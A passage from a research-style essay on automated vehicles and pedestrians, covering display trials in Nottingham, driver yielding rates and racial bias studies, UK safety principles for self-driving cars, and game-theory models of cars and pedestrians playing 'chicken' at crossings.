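Large and colleagues tested external displays outside the laboratory, on a university campus in Nottingham. They hid the driver of a Nissan Leaf in a costume that looked like a car seat, so that the car appeared to be driving itself. A researcher in the back posed as a passenger and controlled the displays. At three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing, the car braked gently and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross.

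One display showed a cartoon face on the bonnet, with eyes that scanned the road. When the eyes reached a waiting pedestrian, the face smiled and a speech bubble said the car was giving way. Another showed a picture of a car with the words "giving way". The third was a strip of light above the windscreen that imitated a single eye, moving from side to side and blinking when the car was yielding. The message came on when the car began to brake and changed before it drove off. This matches the timing that worked best for a driver's look in Onkhar's videos.

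The team analysed video of 520 pedestrians and received 64 survey responses. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, only 17 had noticed the display before they decided, and only 10 said it had influenced them. The survey probably overstates how many pedestrians noticed the display, because the researchers had approached people who showed an obvious interest in the car. 40% of respondents said the car's speed was the most important information for their decision, while 29% chose its distance and 16% the display.

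The clearest difference between the designs was between words and abstract light. Among people who had seen the strip, 15 of 18 found it unclear, while 15 of 23 understood the face and 14 of 23 the picture of the car. Only 5 of 18 trusted the strip, compared with 12 of 23 for the face and 16 of 23 for the car. People liked the face slightly more, but the difference was not significant. The samples were small, and nobody had explained the strip. Pedestrians may still be able to learn an abstract light, since the people in Braunschweig could use one after training.

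The face attracted the most attention. Pedestrians looked at the car for an average of 2.9 seconds when it showed the face and 1.9 seconds when it showed nothing. They also took longer to cross, 8.5 seconds compared with 7.6, and some stopped in the road to take photographs. The researchers attribute this to curiosity, which they expect to fade. Until it does, the face is a poor safety feature because it keeps people in the road longer and focuses their attention on one car.

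Large and colleagues count 53 of the 64 respondents as evidence that the disguise worked, but only 33, about half of all respondents, believed the car was driving itself. The other 20 were not sure. Some of the 47 pedestrians who gestured their thanks may therefore have been thanking a driver they assumed was there.

People answered differently when asked what a future automated vehicle should communicate than when asked about the crossing they had just made. Of 35 answers about future vehicles, 25 named something explicit, such as a hand signal, a light, a sound or eye contact. People seem to want deliberate signals even though they cross mostly by watching the car. Similarly, people told AlAdawy and colleagues that they seek eye contact they can rarely get.

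### Whether cars need displays

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Ergonomic design guidance for external visual communication* in March 2025 as guidance for a future standard. It is the closest thing designers have to a common rulebook. It covers vehicles that only software can drive, from cars to heavy trucks and buses, and treats communication by display as optional. Its guidance on messages deals with how they fit the vehicle's motion, how easily people can learn them and whom they address.

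According to the guidance, motion also has limits as a signal. If a car brakes assertively to make its intention obvious, the driver behind may run into it, and its passengers may feel uncomfortable or sick. A display causes neither problem. However, the guidance assumes that the shape of these vehicles will make it obvious that software is driving, which leaves little reason to fit a status light.

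Toyota's Collaborative Safety Research Center, which contributed to the guidance, highlights its research showing that a vehicle's movement can also communicate and may make some display hardware unnecessary. The worked example from earlier sections supports this for a car approaching at normal speed, which can make its braking easier to read by stopping well short of the pedestrian. A display that lights up at every stop would also add a signal that most pedestrians never got from drivers, who rarely gesture.

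Supporters of displays can answer that people once had to learn indicators too. ISO's history of indicators begins with a 1909 patent for a device that would show a driver's next move with hand-shaped lights, because drivers then signalled with their arms. Manufacturers later tried mechanical arms that swung out from the side of the car, and steady lamps in green, yellow or red. Flashing lamps became almost universal on new cars only around 1965. Manufacturers did settle on an invented signal, but only after about half a century of experiment, and drivers needed it because an indicator can show a turn before the car's movement does.

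Similarly, a car that has already stopped can't show by braking that it will stay. A message that stayed on while the car waited and changed before it moved would have given the family at the kerb some warning. It would not have helped the software interpret their wave, and if the software had been uncertain whether to wait, the display could only have shown that uncertainty. Even so, a display has the most to add when a car has already stopped, and the trials in Leeds, Braunschweig and Nottingham did not test this. They concentrated on cars that were still approaching or had braked to let someone cross, when the car's movement already gives pedestrians some information.

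## When human drivers give way, and to whom

How clearly a car brakes matters only if it yields. Human drivers often don't yield, even when the rules require it, and they treat some pedestrians worse than others. An engineer who wants software to decide when to yield the way people do first needs to know how often people yield and to whom.

### How often drivers stop

Li, Klavins and colleagues (2023) filmed 18 intersections in Minnesota for one to two weeks each for *Identifying Built Environment Factors Influencing Driver Yielding Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections*. From the video, an observer logged 3,314 interactions in which either the driver slowed or stopped, or the pedestrian had to let the car go first. Drivers gave way in 40% of them.

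Few of the sites were close to that average. Two busy crossings accounted for 45% of the interactions, and drivers there gave way 69% of the time. At the other 16 sites combined, drivers gave way 17% of the time. At two of those 16, no driver gave way in 66 interactions.

Minnesota law requires drivers to stop for a pedestrian crossing in a marked crosswalk or at an intersection without one, according to *Guidelines for safer pedestrian crossings* (Stern and Li, 2023), a report on the same research for the state's transport department. Drivers have the same duty in both places, but they yielded far more often at marked crosswalks. Some drivers who passed a person waiting at the kerb may not have broken the law, because its wording covers a person who is "crossing the roadway".

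In *Driver Compliance with Pedestrian Crossings at Non-Signalized Intersections*, Baumanis and Machemehl (2022) had one plainly dressed man attempt every crossing at 17 sites in Austin, Texas, to remove the variation in pedestrian behaviour found in natural encounters. When a car was 150 to 180 feet (46 to 55 metres) away, he leaned or stepped into the crosswalk and looked at the driver. A car travelling at 30 mph was then 3.4 to 4.1 seconds away, close to the four-second gap in the Leeds simulator. If the driver carried on, the man stayed where he was and tried the next driver. Of 588 drivers in the near lane, 85 slowed or stopped.

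| Crossing type | Sites | Average yielding rate of the sites | Lowest and highest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, marked | 6 | 49.0% | 14.5% and 70.4% |
| Minnesota, unmarked | 12 | 10.7% | 0% and 43.0% |
| Austin, raised concrete island | 3 | 33.7% | 16.7% and 66.7% |
| Austin, marked | 7 | 14.0% | 3.3% and 35.7% |
| Austin, island formed by flexible posts | 5 | 10.1% | 4.3% and 20.5% |
| Austin, unmarked | 2 | 1.0% | 0% and 1.9% |

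In both places, drivers yielded least at unmarked crossings. The figure for concrete islands depends heavily on one crossing, where 20 of 30 drivers gave way, compared with about one in six at the other two. Baumanis and Machemehl found that differences this large between crossing types would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the Austin results alone aren't enough to establish how much crossing design matters.

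British drivers do no better at side roads. Under Rule H2 of the Highway Code, drivers turning into a road should give way to anyone crossing it or waiting to cross. O'Toole, Christie and Poulter (2025), in *Driver compliance with the 2022 UK highway code rule on giving way*, observed 809 encounters in London between pedestrians and drivers turning into a side road. Only 31% of the drivers followed the rule. Transport Scotland reports that pedestrians get priority in fewer than half of interactions at side roads in Scotland.

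Drivers overstate how often they give way. Transport Scotland cites a 2023 survey by the RAC, a British motoring organisation, in which 71% of drivers said they now give way to people waiting at a junction, but only 24% said other drivers did the same for them when they were on foot. An automated vehicle modelled on what drivers say they do, rather than on observations of them, would give way considerably more often than the average driver.

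### What raises or lowers the rate

Speed had the strongest association with yielding in Minnesota. Each extra mile per hour cut the odds that a driver would yield by 21%. In Li and colleagues' model, if a driver doing 20 mph has a 50% chance of yielding, a driver doing 30 mph in the same place has about an 8% chance. Part of this result is circular, because the team timed each car between two points at the intersection, so a driver who had already begun to yield counted as slow. But speed also makes yielding harder, because a car braking at a given rate needs more than twice as much distance to stop from 30 mph as from 20 mph.

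The Minnesota results on road width contradict each other. Drivers yielded less on roads with more lanes in the raw counts, but in the statistical model each extra foot of width raised the odds of yielding by 10%. The model uses five fixed features of each site, such as the distance to the nearest park and whether there are restaurants or bars nearby, and leaves out crosswalk markings. With only 18 sites, five features are nearly enough to identify each one, so the apparent effect of width may be due to something else about those streets.

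Malenje, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China*, found that extra lanes made yielding much less likely. They used a drone to film 13 crosswalks between junctions and recorded 11,860 data points. In their final model, the log-odds of a driver yielding are:

1.29 + 2.94 × gap in seconds − 8.46 × number of lanes + 0.73 × people waiting + 3.01 if the pedestrian is on the central island + 11.91 if police cameras watch the street

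Dividing the other numbers by 2.94 converts them into seconds of gap. An extra lane has the same effect as shortening the gap by 2.9 seconds, a police camera has the same effect as lengthening it by 4.1 seconds, and each extra person waiting has the same effect as lengthening it by a quarter of a second. For one person at the kerb of a two-lane street, the model predicts that the driver will probably yield once the gap passes 5.1 seconds, or one second if there is a camera.

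These numbers are hard to interpret as a measure of drivers' courtesy. Malenje and colleagues define the gap as the time between successive vehicles, which is not quite the time an approaching car needs to reach the crossing. Some of their published examples count a driver as yielding when the gap was more than 13 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to cross without the driver's help. The model therefore partly describes when people have room to cross. The size of its camera effect is also uncertain, because it compares six streets with cameras to seven without. Still, drivers plausibly yield more when they think the police are watching, and if so, the human yielding that engineers record in Shanghai depends on which streets they film.

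The evidence on groups is more consistent. Drivers in London and Shanghai yielded more readily to several people than to one. The raw Minnesota counts show the same pattern, although group size had no significant effect once the analysis included other factors.

Professional drivers also seem to yield more. In Minnesota, bus and truck drivers yielded most often, and drivers of saloon cars and SUVs yielded less. In London, taxi drivers were more likely to yield than other drivers. This could be because of training, or because buses and trucks move slowly and often stop anyway.

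Equipment at the crossing can outweigh all of this. Baumanis and Machemehl cite an earlier Texas experiment in which 86% of drivers yielded at crossings with rapidly flashing beacons and 89% at crossings with beacons that also show red. At the two unmarked crossings they studied in Austin, one driver in 91 yielded. Yielding rates within one state therefore ranged from about 1% to nearly 90%. Software that copied human yielding rates would need a different rate for every kind of street, and on many streets that rate would be close to zero.

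### Pedestrians whom drivers pass more often

Drivers also respond to who is crossing. In *Disparities in Pedestrian Crossing and Driver Yielding Behaviors*, Haddad, Podnar and colleagues coded more than 1,000 hours of video from two intersections in Austin. They recorded 20,995 pedestrian crossings and 3,124 interactions between pedestrians and vehicles, and modelled when drivers failed to yield although the law required it.

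The strongest predictor of a driver not yielding was the pedestrian's own conduct, such as jaywalking or crossing against a signal. Drivers were also less likely to yield to pedestrians who were older, Black or Brown, male, crossing alone, or showing visible signs of housing insecurity. The model controlled for non-compliant crossing, so these differences do not simply reflect some groups breaking the rules more often.

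The recordings show real encounters between drivers and pedestrians, but the differences could have other explanations. People of different ages may approach the kerb differently, and coders had to judge race and housing status from video. Two intersections in one city are also weak evidence of how large the differences are elsewhere.

In a staged experiment, *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015) had three Black men and three White men approach an unsignalised, marked crosswalk in downtown Portland, Oregon, after training them to do so in the same way. Across 88 trials with 173 drivers, the Black pedestrians were passed by twice as many cars as the White pedestrians before a driver yielded, and waited 32% longer.

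If the trials were evenly divided between Black and White pedestrians, and the 173 drivers include the one who finally stopped in each trial, then 85 drivers drove past, about 57 of them past a Black man and 28 past a White man. As a rough estimate, a driver would then have had about a 61% chance of stopping for a White man and a 44% chance of stopping for a Black man.

The experiment was small, with three pedestrians in each group, so a difference in height or manner between individuals could look like a difference between races, and training can only partly prevent that. All six were men and all the trials took place at one crosswalk, so the experiment cannot show how drivers treat women, or whether the gap is the same on a faster road. Its result is useful mainly because it agrees in direction with the much larger Austin study, which did not control how pedestrians behaved. A follow-up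 by the Portland team, *Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, leaves open whether the bias is conscious.

### The argument against copying drivers' choices

These findings are the basis of the ethical objection to software that yields as people do. A car that faithfully copied ordinary driving would copy choices that break the law, choices made through inattention and choices that depend on a pedestrian's race. It would also copy the way some drivers speed up to discourage people from crossing, which was reported in earlier research that Malenje and colleagues review.

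Software that copies human drivers could also treat pedestrians worse than human drivers do. At a side road where 31% of drivers yield, independently of each other, about two cars pass on average before one stops. The next driver may be more considerate, or may have noticed the pedestrian. If every car ran software that made the most common human choice, none would stop. Such software could also turn a bias into a rule. In the rough Portland figures, 61% of drivers stopped for a White man and 44% for a Black man, so the software would always stop for the White man and never for the Black man. Software that chose at random in the human proportions would avoid this extreme, but it would keep the original bias, and whether a car stopped would be a matter of chance.

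A company's responsibility also differs from a driver's. A driver who passes someone at the kerb makes one decision, perhaps without thinking, but a company that knowingly builds the same behaviour into thousands of cars has adopted it as a policy.

Uniformity also has an advantage. If a company finds that its cars drive past some people more often than others, it can correct every car with one update, whereas nobody could retrain the 173 drivers in Portland that quickly. The objection to copying biased choices still stands, but this weakens any suggestion that automated cars must be less fair than human drivers. The company does have to look for the difference before it can correct it, and bias can enter trained software without anyone intending it.

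It also makes little sense for software to copy a driver's failure to yield when the cause is a human limit it doesn't share, such as slow reactions. Suppose a pedestrian appears when a car travelling at 30 mph is three seconds, or 40 metres, away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 20 metres left and must brake at 4.5 metres per second squared to stop at the crossing, which is harder than the Leeds drivers usually braked, even at that gap. Software that reacts in half a second has 33.5 metres left and needs to brake at only 2.7 metres per second squared, the same as the human driver would need with a four-second gap. The driver may have a good reason to carry on, but that reason doesn't apply to the software.

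Sensors that cover all directions remove other excuses, such as having looked the other way, but they cannot see through obstacles. In Minnesota, drivers yielded least where trees stood at most corners of the intersection, and trees may also block the view of a camera on a car's roof. Software has limits too, as with the car that could not interpret a family's wave. An automated vehicle's threshold for yielding should therefore depend on what it can sense and how quickly it can stop, which will make it more cautious than a human driver in some situations.

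### Copying careful and competent drivers

People who favour imitation can answer this objection by proposing to copy good drivers instead of average ones. British law has adopted a similar idea. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to set out principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. These principles must aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

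The government's page on *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for assessing human drivers. A court that applies such a benchmark asks whether someone drove as they should have, without asking how many other drivers would have done the same.

In June 2026 the government published a draft of the principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government's main reasons are that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard and that a draft United Nations regulation uses nearly the same words. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final version to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers.

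The consultation says that careful and competent drivers are better than average ones, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or not always careful. It also reports that an earlier call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent". Members of the public in government workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous and described it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. One suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority has a more concrete standard for one type of automated driving, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

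Four of the ten draft principles are most relevant to pedestrians, though none of the four sets how often a car should stop for someone at the kerb. Vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code (principle 1). They should behave predictably, in ways other road users understand, and signal their intentions clearly (principle 5). They should avoid disproportionately increasing risk to any group (principle 6), and interact safely with all road users, including by being considerate around pedestrians, children, and older and disabled people (principle 7).

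Principle 10 comes closest to regulating the imitation of human drivers. Under this principle, any data developers use from human drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules".

If developers keep only the drivers who followed Rule H2 at the London side roads, they remove the 69% who turned across a waiting pedestrian. Every driver left in the data gave way, so the data represent an ideal. A car that met principle 1 would also give way there, although the rule is only advice and most human drivers ignore it. In such cases, the Highway Code determines what the car should do, and the recordings add only examples of how to do it.

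Away from junctions and crossings, the Code mostly lets drivers decide whether to stop for someone waiting at the kerb. A sober, attentive driver breaks no rule there by carrying on or by stopping out of courtesy. Filtering out drivers who are impaired, inattentive or breaking rules therefore leaves both kinds of driver in the data, and "careful and competent" again only describes what such drivers happen to do. The filter can also leave bias in the data, because a driver who stops as a favour for some people and not for others may be sober and attentive and follow every traffic rule.

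The standard is also about safety, while much of the unfairness in the evidence is about waiting times. A fleet that made Black pedestrians wait 32% longer but never hit anyone might not increase the risk to any group, so it might not breach principle 6. It could breach principle 7 if the regulator reads "considerate" broadly.

The effect of yielding on safety is uncertain. Baumanis and Machemehl use yielding rates to estimate crash risk because crashes are too rare to count at a few sites. But Stern and Li compared crash histories with yielding rates in Minnesota and found no significant correlation. With 18 sites, they could easily have missed a correlation, and pedestrians may avoid crashes at the worst crossings by waiting longer or going elsewhere. Still, if yielding and crashes are only weakly related, an automated vehicle could meet a safety standard while rarely yielding to pedestrians.

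Copying good drivers works best where a rule makes clear which drivers are good. Where no rule does, a company or regulator has to decide how considerate the car should be.

### Someone standing at the kerb

Supporters of imitation have a better argument when they point to drivers' judgement about who wants to cross. A person beside the road may be waiting for a friend, reading a phone or about to turn the corner. Experienced drivers often pass such people without slowing, and traffic would suffer if they slowed each time. The team that recorded street crossings in Leeds also left out people who showed no interest in crossing. Software that treats everyone near the kerb as wanting to cross would stop for many people who don't.

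*Yield decisions and perceived right-of-way at junctions* (Poulter, O'Toole and Christie, 2026) cites research in which drivers were 1.83 times as likely to give way to someone already in a crosswalk as to someone still on the pavement. But the people on the pavement include some who do not want to cross, whom drivers are right to ignore, and others who are waiting for a car to stop. Under Rule H2, turning drivers should give way to people who are waiting as well as to those already crossing.

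Pedestrians who wait at the kerb often want to cross but are being cautious. In the Minnesota study, according to the magazine InTransition, only 4% of pedestrians started to cross before there was a sufficient gap, while more than 35% kept waiting even after one had opened. If drivers yield mainly to people who step out, cautious pedestrians are left waiting. This probably most disadvantages people with good reason not to step in front of a car, such as those who walk slowly or have trouble judging its speed.

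Some of this may come from ignorance of the rule. Poulter and colleagues showed 584 British drivers photographs of side roads for 1.5 seconds each and asked how likely they were to give way. Drivers who knew about the new priority said they were more likely to yield. The RAC survey gives reason for caution about stated intentions like these, but the result is another reason not to copy drivers here, because engineers can program the rule into the software even if some drivers don't know it.

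A rough calculation gives an idea of how sure the software needs to be that someone wants to cross. Drivers who yielded on the street in Leeds lost about 2.6 seconds. At the two Minnesota sites where nobody yielded, pedestrians waited 14 and 19 seconds on average, compared with 5 and 8 at the two busiest sites, where most drivers yielded. If yielding delays the car by 2.6 seconds and saves a pedestrian about ten, it saves time overall whenever more than about one in four people standing there want to cross. This counts a passenger's second as equal to a pedestrian's and ignores the cars behind, and heavier traffic may explain some of the longer waits. Even so, it suggests that a car should yield to many people whose intentions are unclear, well before they step into the road.

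Automated vehicles should copy drivers' ability to tell who wants to cross from cues such as whether a person faces the road, watches the traffic or walks towards the kerb, but not their habit of waiting for the pedestrian to step out before giving way. The two are hard to separate in recordings, because a driver who correctly ignored a bystander and one who ignored a hesitant pedestrian both drove past. Software trained on those recordings might treat an older person's hesitation as a lack of interest in crossing. Developers could check for this by comparing how long their cars leave different groups of people waiting, as the observers in Portland did for human drivers.

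## What happens if a car always gives way

If an automated vehicle gives way to everyone who might want to cross, pedestrians will eventually notice and could then step out whenever they liked. On a busy street, the car might never get past them. Robotics researchers use the term "freezing robot problem" for cases where a robot is too cautious around people to make more than a little progress, if any. This problem is the strongest argument for giving an automated vehicle some of a human driver's assertiveness.

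Adam Millard-Ball was among the first to apply this reasoning to cars, in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). He modelled a crossing as a game of "crosswalk chicken", in which the pedestrian gave way to a human driver but went ahead of a self-driving car (UC Santa Cruz, *Driving change*). Stepping out in front of a human driver is risky because the driver might be drunk or distracted, but a pedestrian can count on the software to brake. Millard-Ball compared the passenger's experience to a drive among crowds of five-year-olds with no adults in sight (UC Santa Cruz, *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

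Millard-Ball also sees benefits in this. Slower car journeys could push people towards walking and cycling, and he suggests that planners could use the opportunity to design streets around pedestrians. Cars would wait longer, but pedestrians would spend less time waiting at the kerb.

Millard-Ball notes in his own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), that pedestrians can cross safely at will only where the car has room to stop. A car travelling at 30 mph that reacts in half a second and then brakes as hard as dry tarmac allows needs about 20 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.5 seconds without braking. However cautious its software, it cannot stop for someone who steps out when it is less than 1.5 seconds away. Someone who steps out when it is two seconds away forces it to brake at about 4.5 metres per second squared, and relies on its sensors as well as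 its brakes.

The argument also holds only if pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out. In the German trial described earlier, fewer than one in five could, though a robotaxi with sensors on its roof is easier to recognise. Drivers also give way more often today than Millard-Ball assumes. He writes that pedestrians invariably yield to cars, but drivers in the Minnesota recordings gave way 40% of the time.

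### A game of chicken with numbers

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crossing, the car and the pedestrian each choose to go or yield. Suppose that yielding loses two seconds and a crash is as bad as losing *C* seconds.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | Both lose 2 s | Pedestrian loses 2 s, car loses nothing |
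| Pedestrian goes | Car loses 2 s, pedestrian loses nothing | Both lose *C* s |

If the car goes with probability *q*, a pedestrian who goes loses *qC* seconds on average, while one who yields always loses two. The two choices are equally good when:

*q* = 2/*C*

If a crash is as bad as losing 100 seconds, *q* is 2%. A pedestrian should wait if the car goes more often than that and step out if it goes less often. If the car never goes, the pedestrian should always step out. The pedestrian then loses no time, and the car loses two seconds at every encounter.

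The same calculation gives the car's best reply to the pedestrian. If each side goes 2% of the time, they both go in one encounter in 2,500. If a crash is instead treated as equivalent to losing a million seconds, or about 12 days, which is more realistic, each side needs to go only twice in a million encounters, and both would go about four times in a trillion. Supporters of assertive cars can therefore argue that a tiny threat is enough because crashes are so bad.

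But in this single game, the threat does not save the car any time. When both sides go 2% of the time, each still loses two seconds on average, the same as if it always yielded. In 96% of encounters, both stop and wait. To save time, the car has to move after the pedestrian has yielded, which it cannot do if both sides choose once and at the same moment.

### Repeating the game as the two draw nearer

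In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) modelled the encounter between a car and a pedestrian as a series of games called Sequential Chicken. The model divides each side's path into boxes. On every turn, the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move fast, by two boxes, or slow, by one. If only one slows, the other goes first and both move at full speed from then on. If they make the same choice, they remain level and play again, closer to the collision point. The value of a choice depends on the position it leads to, so a computer solves the positions nearest the collision point first and works backwards.

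In the solution, each side becomes more likely to slow down as the two get closer. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of slowing on the first turn, then 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on the next four. They stay tied if both slow or neither does, which happens 82% of the time on the first turn and 50% on the fifth. After five turns, only about 8% of encounters are still tied, so one side has nearly always given way well before a collision is close.

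The probability of slowing rises towards one half but no further because of the model's rules. A crash happens if both players are in the last two boxes before the paths meet. When both players are three boxes away, they enter those boxes together if both move fast, and a turn later if both move slowly. Only opposite choices avoid the crash, so each player can do little better than choose between the two speeds at random, with equal probability.

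They have to choose at random because the model does not let either side stop, which keeps the calculation finite. A real car can stop, but if pedestrians know that it always will at the last moment, the game is again the one where *q* is zero. Fox and colleagues conclude that the best play for both sides must include some chance of a collision. This holds when position is the only signal, and they suggest that other kinds of signalling could reduce the chance.

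### Twenty crossings in front of a slow vehicle

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) were the first to let the model control a real vehicle among real people. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed 20 times in front of a small one-person electric vehicle. The vehicle could not exceed 0.2 metres per second, less than half a mile per hour. To slow the pedestrians by a similar proportion, the researchers had them take small steps and put one foot on every floor tile.

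A researcher rode in the vehicle and held down a handle that cut the power to the motors when released. Only this handle could stop the vehicle from hitting someone, because the team had removed pedestrians from the images its navigation software used to avoid obstacles. The written instructions told volunteers that the vehicle would change its speed to let them pass or to try to pass in front of them, "like a human driver". If the researcher had to stop the vehicle for a volunteer's safety, the volunteer would count as "dead" and the crossing as failed.

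Every half second, the software checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were due to reach the same point at about the same time. If they were, the model chose full speed or half speed. It assumed that a crash was as bad as losing 100 seconds.

Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were contested in this way. Pedestrians went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The chance that a pedestrian had already yielded rose from about zero at four metres from the collision point to almost one at the end, in an S-shaped curve much like the model's. The model's curve fitted best with a crash penalty of three seconds, far below the 100 used in the vehicle's software.

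The 57% is a poor guide to who would win on a street. After each crossing, the researcher moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the vehicle had. This produced many contested crossings, but it also pushed the results towards an even split.

A crash cost of three seconds is unrealistically low. In the single game above, it would make each side go two times out of three. Soni and Fox point out that the low speed made injury unlikely and that volunteers knew a person could stop the vehicle. Their model also counts a near miss as a crash. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) describes earlier experiments that gave a similar figure when two people walked towards each other in a laboratory. In virtual reality, with a simulated car, the figure was close to infinite. The crash cost seems to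 depend mostly on how dangerous the setting feels, so engineers cannot take a value from one setting and use it in another.

The vehicle hit nobody, but the researcher made three emergency stops. The volunteers involved all said they had been deliberately testing the person holding the handle, and would not have been so aggressive without that safeguard. As the freezing robot argument predicts, they pushed in because they knew the vehicle would stop. But this happened in only three of 540 crossings.

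The model predicts that people will yield about half the time in the last metre, but apart from those three cases, almost everyone yielded. Soni and Fox suggest that people froze in surprise. A simpler explanation is that people can stand still, which the model does not allow.

A car at 30 mph moves 67 times as fast as the vehicle in this experiment, and at the same weight it would hit with about 4,500 times the energy. The results therefore cannot show how people behave when a mistake could kill them, or whether they could read the car's choices in the few seconds a real approach takes. The team also did not test a vehicle that always yielded, so the experiment does not show whether such a vehicle would freeze, or whether one that plays chicken would get through any faster.

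### Whether a car may threaten people

In a consultation that opened in 2018, the UK's law commissions asked whether a car should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who does not move risks injury. Of the 125 respondents who addressed the question, around 60 were strongly against and around 30 argued in favour, mostly with limits, according to the analysis the Scottish Law Commission published in 2019. People chose whether to respond, so these numbers don't measure public opinion.

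Several respondents worried about people who cannot respond to a threat. A blind person may not know that a car is edging forward, and a wheelchair user may not be able to get out of its way in time. The model assumes that both sides see each other and can choose. If a pedestrian cannot, the threat puts them in danger without deterring them.

Charles Fox, who helped develop Sequential Chicken, gave the strongest support. He argued that a vehicle must be able to carry out a "credible threat" to hit people or harm them in some smaller way, or it will make no progress. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, where carrying out the threat would be extremely rare. Wayve, a British company that develops driving software, said cars would probably need to edge through in most urban centres.

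Camara and Fox accept much of the objection. They call deliberately causing an occasional crash "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution", and warn that the law might treat a programmed collision as premeditated. Waymo has made its robotaxis drive more assertively, which a car can do without being programmed to hit people.

In their model, the car also goes first more often when a crash would be worse for the pedestrian than for the car. Camara and Fox point out that this makes it rational for people in a hurry to buy heavy vehicles, and that game theory would suggest taxing those vehicles. A car that copied this part of human driving would take priority over pedestrians because they are easier to hurt.

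Camara and Fox propose that, to avoid collisions, the car should come close enough to make people uncomfortable. The same equations work if the car replaces rare, terrible harm with frequent, minor discomfort. They draw on the anthropologist Edward Hall, who in 1966 described zones of personal space around the body, including a personal zone extending to 1.2 metres and a social zone extending to 3.6 metres.

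A car that relied on mild discomfort to deter pedestrians would have to intimidate them often. If the discomfort is as bad as losing *D* seconds, the car has to cause it with probability 2/*D* to make waiting as attractive as stepping out. That means one contested encounter in five if the discomfort is as bad as losing ten seconds, and two in three if it is as bad as losing three, the figure Soni and Fox fitted. If it is less bad than losing two seconds, even causing it every time would not be enough.

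How close a car can safely come to a pedestrian also depends on its speed. At 5 mph, a car that reacts in half a second can stop within about 1.5 metres, so it can safely enter the 3.6-metre zone. At 30 mph it needs 20 metres. Camara and Fox define a "trust zone", which they link to Hall's social distance, where the driver can still prevent a crash but the pedestrian can no longer get out of the way. By their formulas, the zone is roughly 20 to 35 metres from a car doing 30 mph if the pedestrian takes a second to react and walks at 1.1 metres per second. To use this zone as a deterrent, the car would have to keep driving at someone in the road until only full braking could save them.

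The reply is therefore plausible only at walking pace, for example in a car park or a crowd leaving a stadium. Even there, discomfort may fade if people learn that the car never touches them, since a close car is unpleasant partly because they think it might. The reply also conflicts with principles that the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety, a British road-safety body, submitted to the same consultation. Norbury wrote on its behalf, in *Response to the Law Commissions 'joint preliminary consultation paper' on Automated Vehicles*, that automated vehicles must make vulnerable road users feel safe, for example by not passing close to them.

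One respondent to the law commissions, Apollo Vehicle Safety, drew a more useful distinction between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately allowing the car to make contact. Human drivers edge forward at low speed without meaning to hit anyone. An automated car could copy that, provided it stops for anyone who stays in front of it.

### Whether people exploit cautious cars

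The clearest evidence of exploitation comes from drivers in an online game. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), 55 people in the United States each drove a car over a one-lane bridge 20 times, with an automated car coming the other way. The sooner they crossed, the more they earned, up to 13 cents a round. The automated car backed off the bridge to avoid a collision even when it had the right of way. About 85% of the players forced it back at least once.

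For 37 of the players, the automated car retaliated. If a player had forced it to back off, it honked throughout the next round and blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds, which cut the player's earnings to two cents at most. Most of these players soon stopped forcing it to back off, while players whose car never retaliated kept doing so much longer. Only 32% of the players who met no retaliation called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of those who did.

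The game involved no danger and paid people by the second, so it probably exaggerates how many people would do this on a road. The remedy would also be hard to use with pedestrians, because it depends on the same car meeting the same person again, and a car that blocked a crossing to punish one pedestrian would delay everyone else. Cooper and colleagues also did not separate the effect of the honking from that of the delay.

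The best evidence on pedestrians is a virtual-reality experiment. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, 2022) asked 36 people to deliver pizzas across a busy street. After the first wave of cars, a gap of about three seconds opened. Participants could cross in front of the next car or wait for the whole second wave to pass. They knew that automated cars would always stop, while human drivers might not respond to a hand gesture.

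Şahin and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of crossing was 73% in front of an automated car and 26% in front of a human-driven one. When they looked only at trials in which the human-driven car posed no greater risk, the figures were 71% and 72%. People seemed to respond to the certainty that the car would stop, not to the automation itself. The second comparison is weaker because the researchers chose its trials partly by what the participants had done in them.

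The researchers had also told people how the automated cars would behave. The experiment therefore shows what pedestrians might do once they believe a car will stop, but not how quickly or how widely they would come to believe it.

Without such instructions, the evidence is mixed. In a survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025), pedestrians were more cautious in front of automated vehicles than manual ones in all but one scenario. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* reports no overall difference in how often drivers took advantage of automated and human-driven cars. The odds that aggressive drivers did so were 2.64 times as high with automated cars, but the test of whether driving style changed the effect was not significant.

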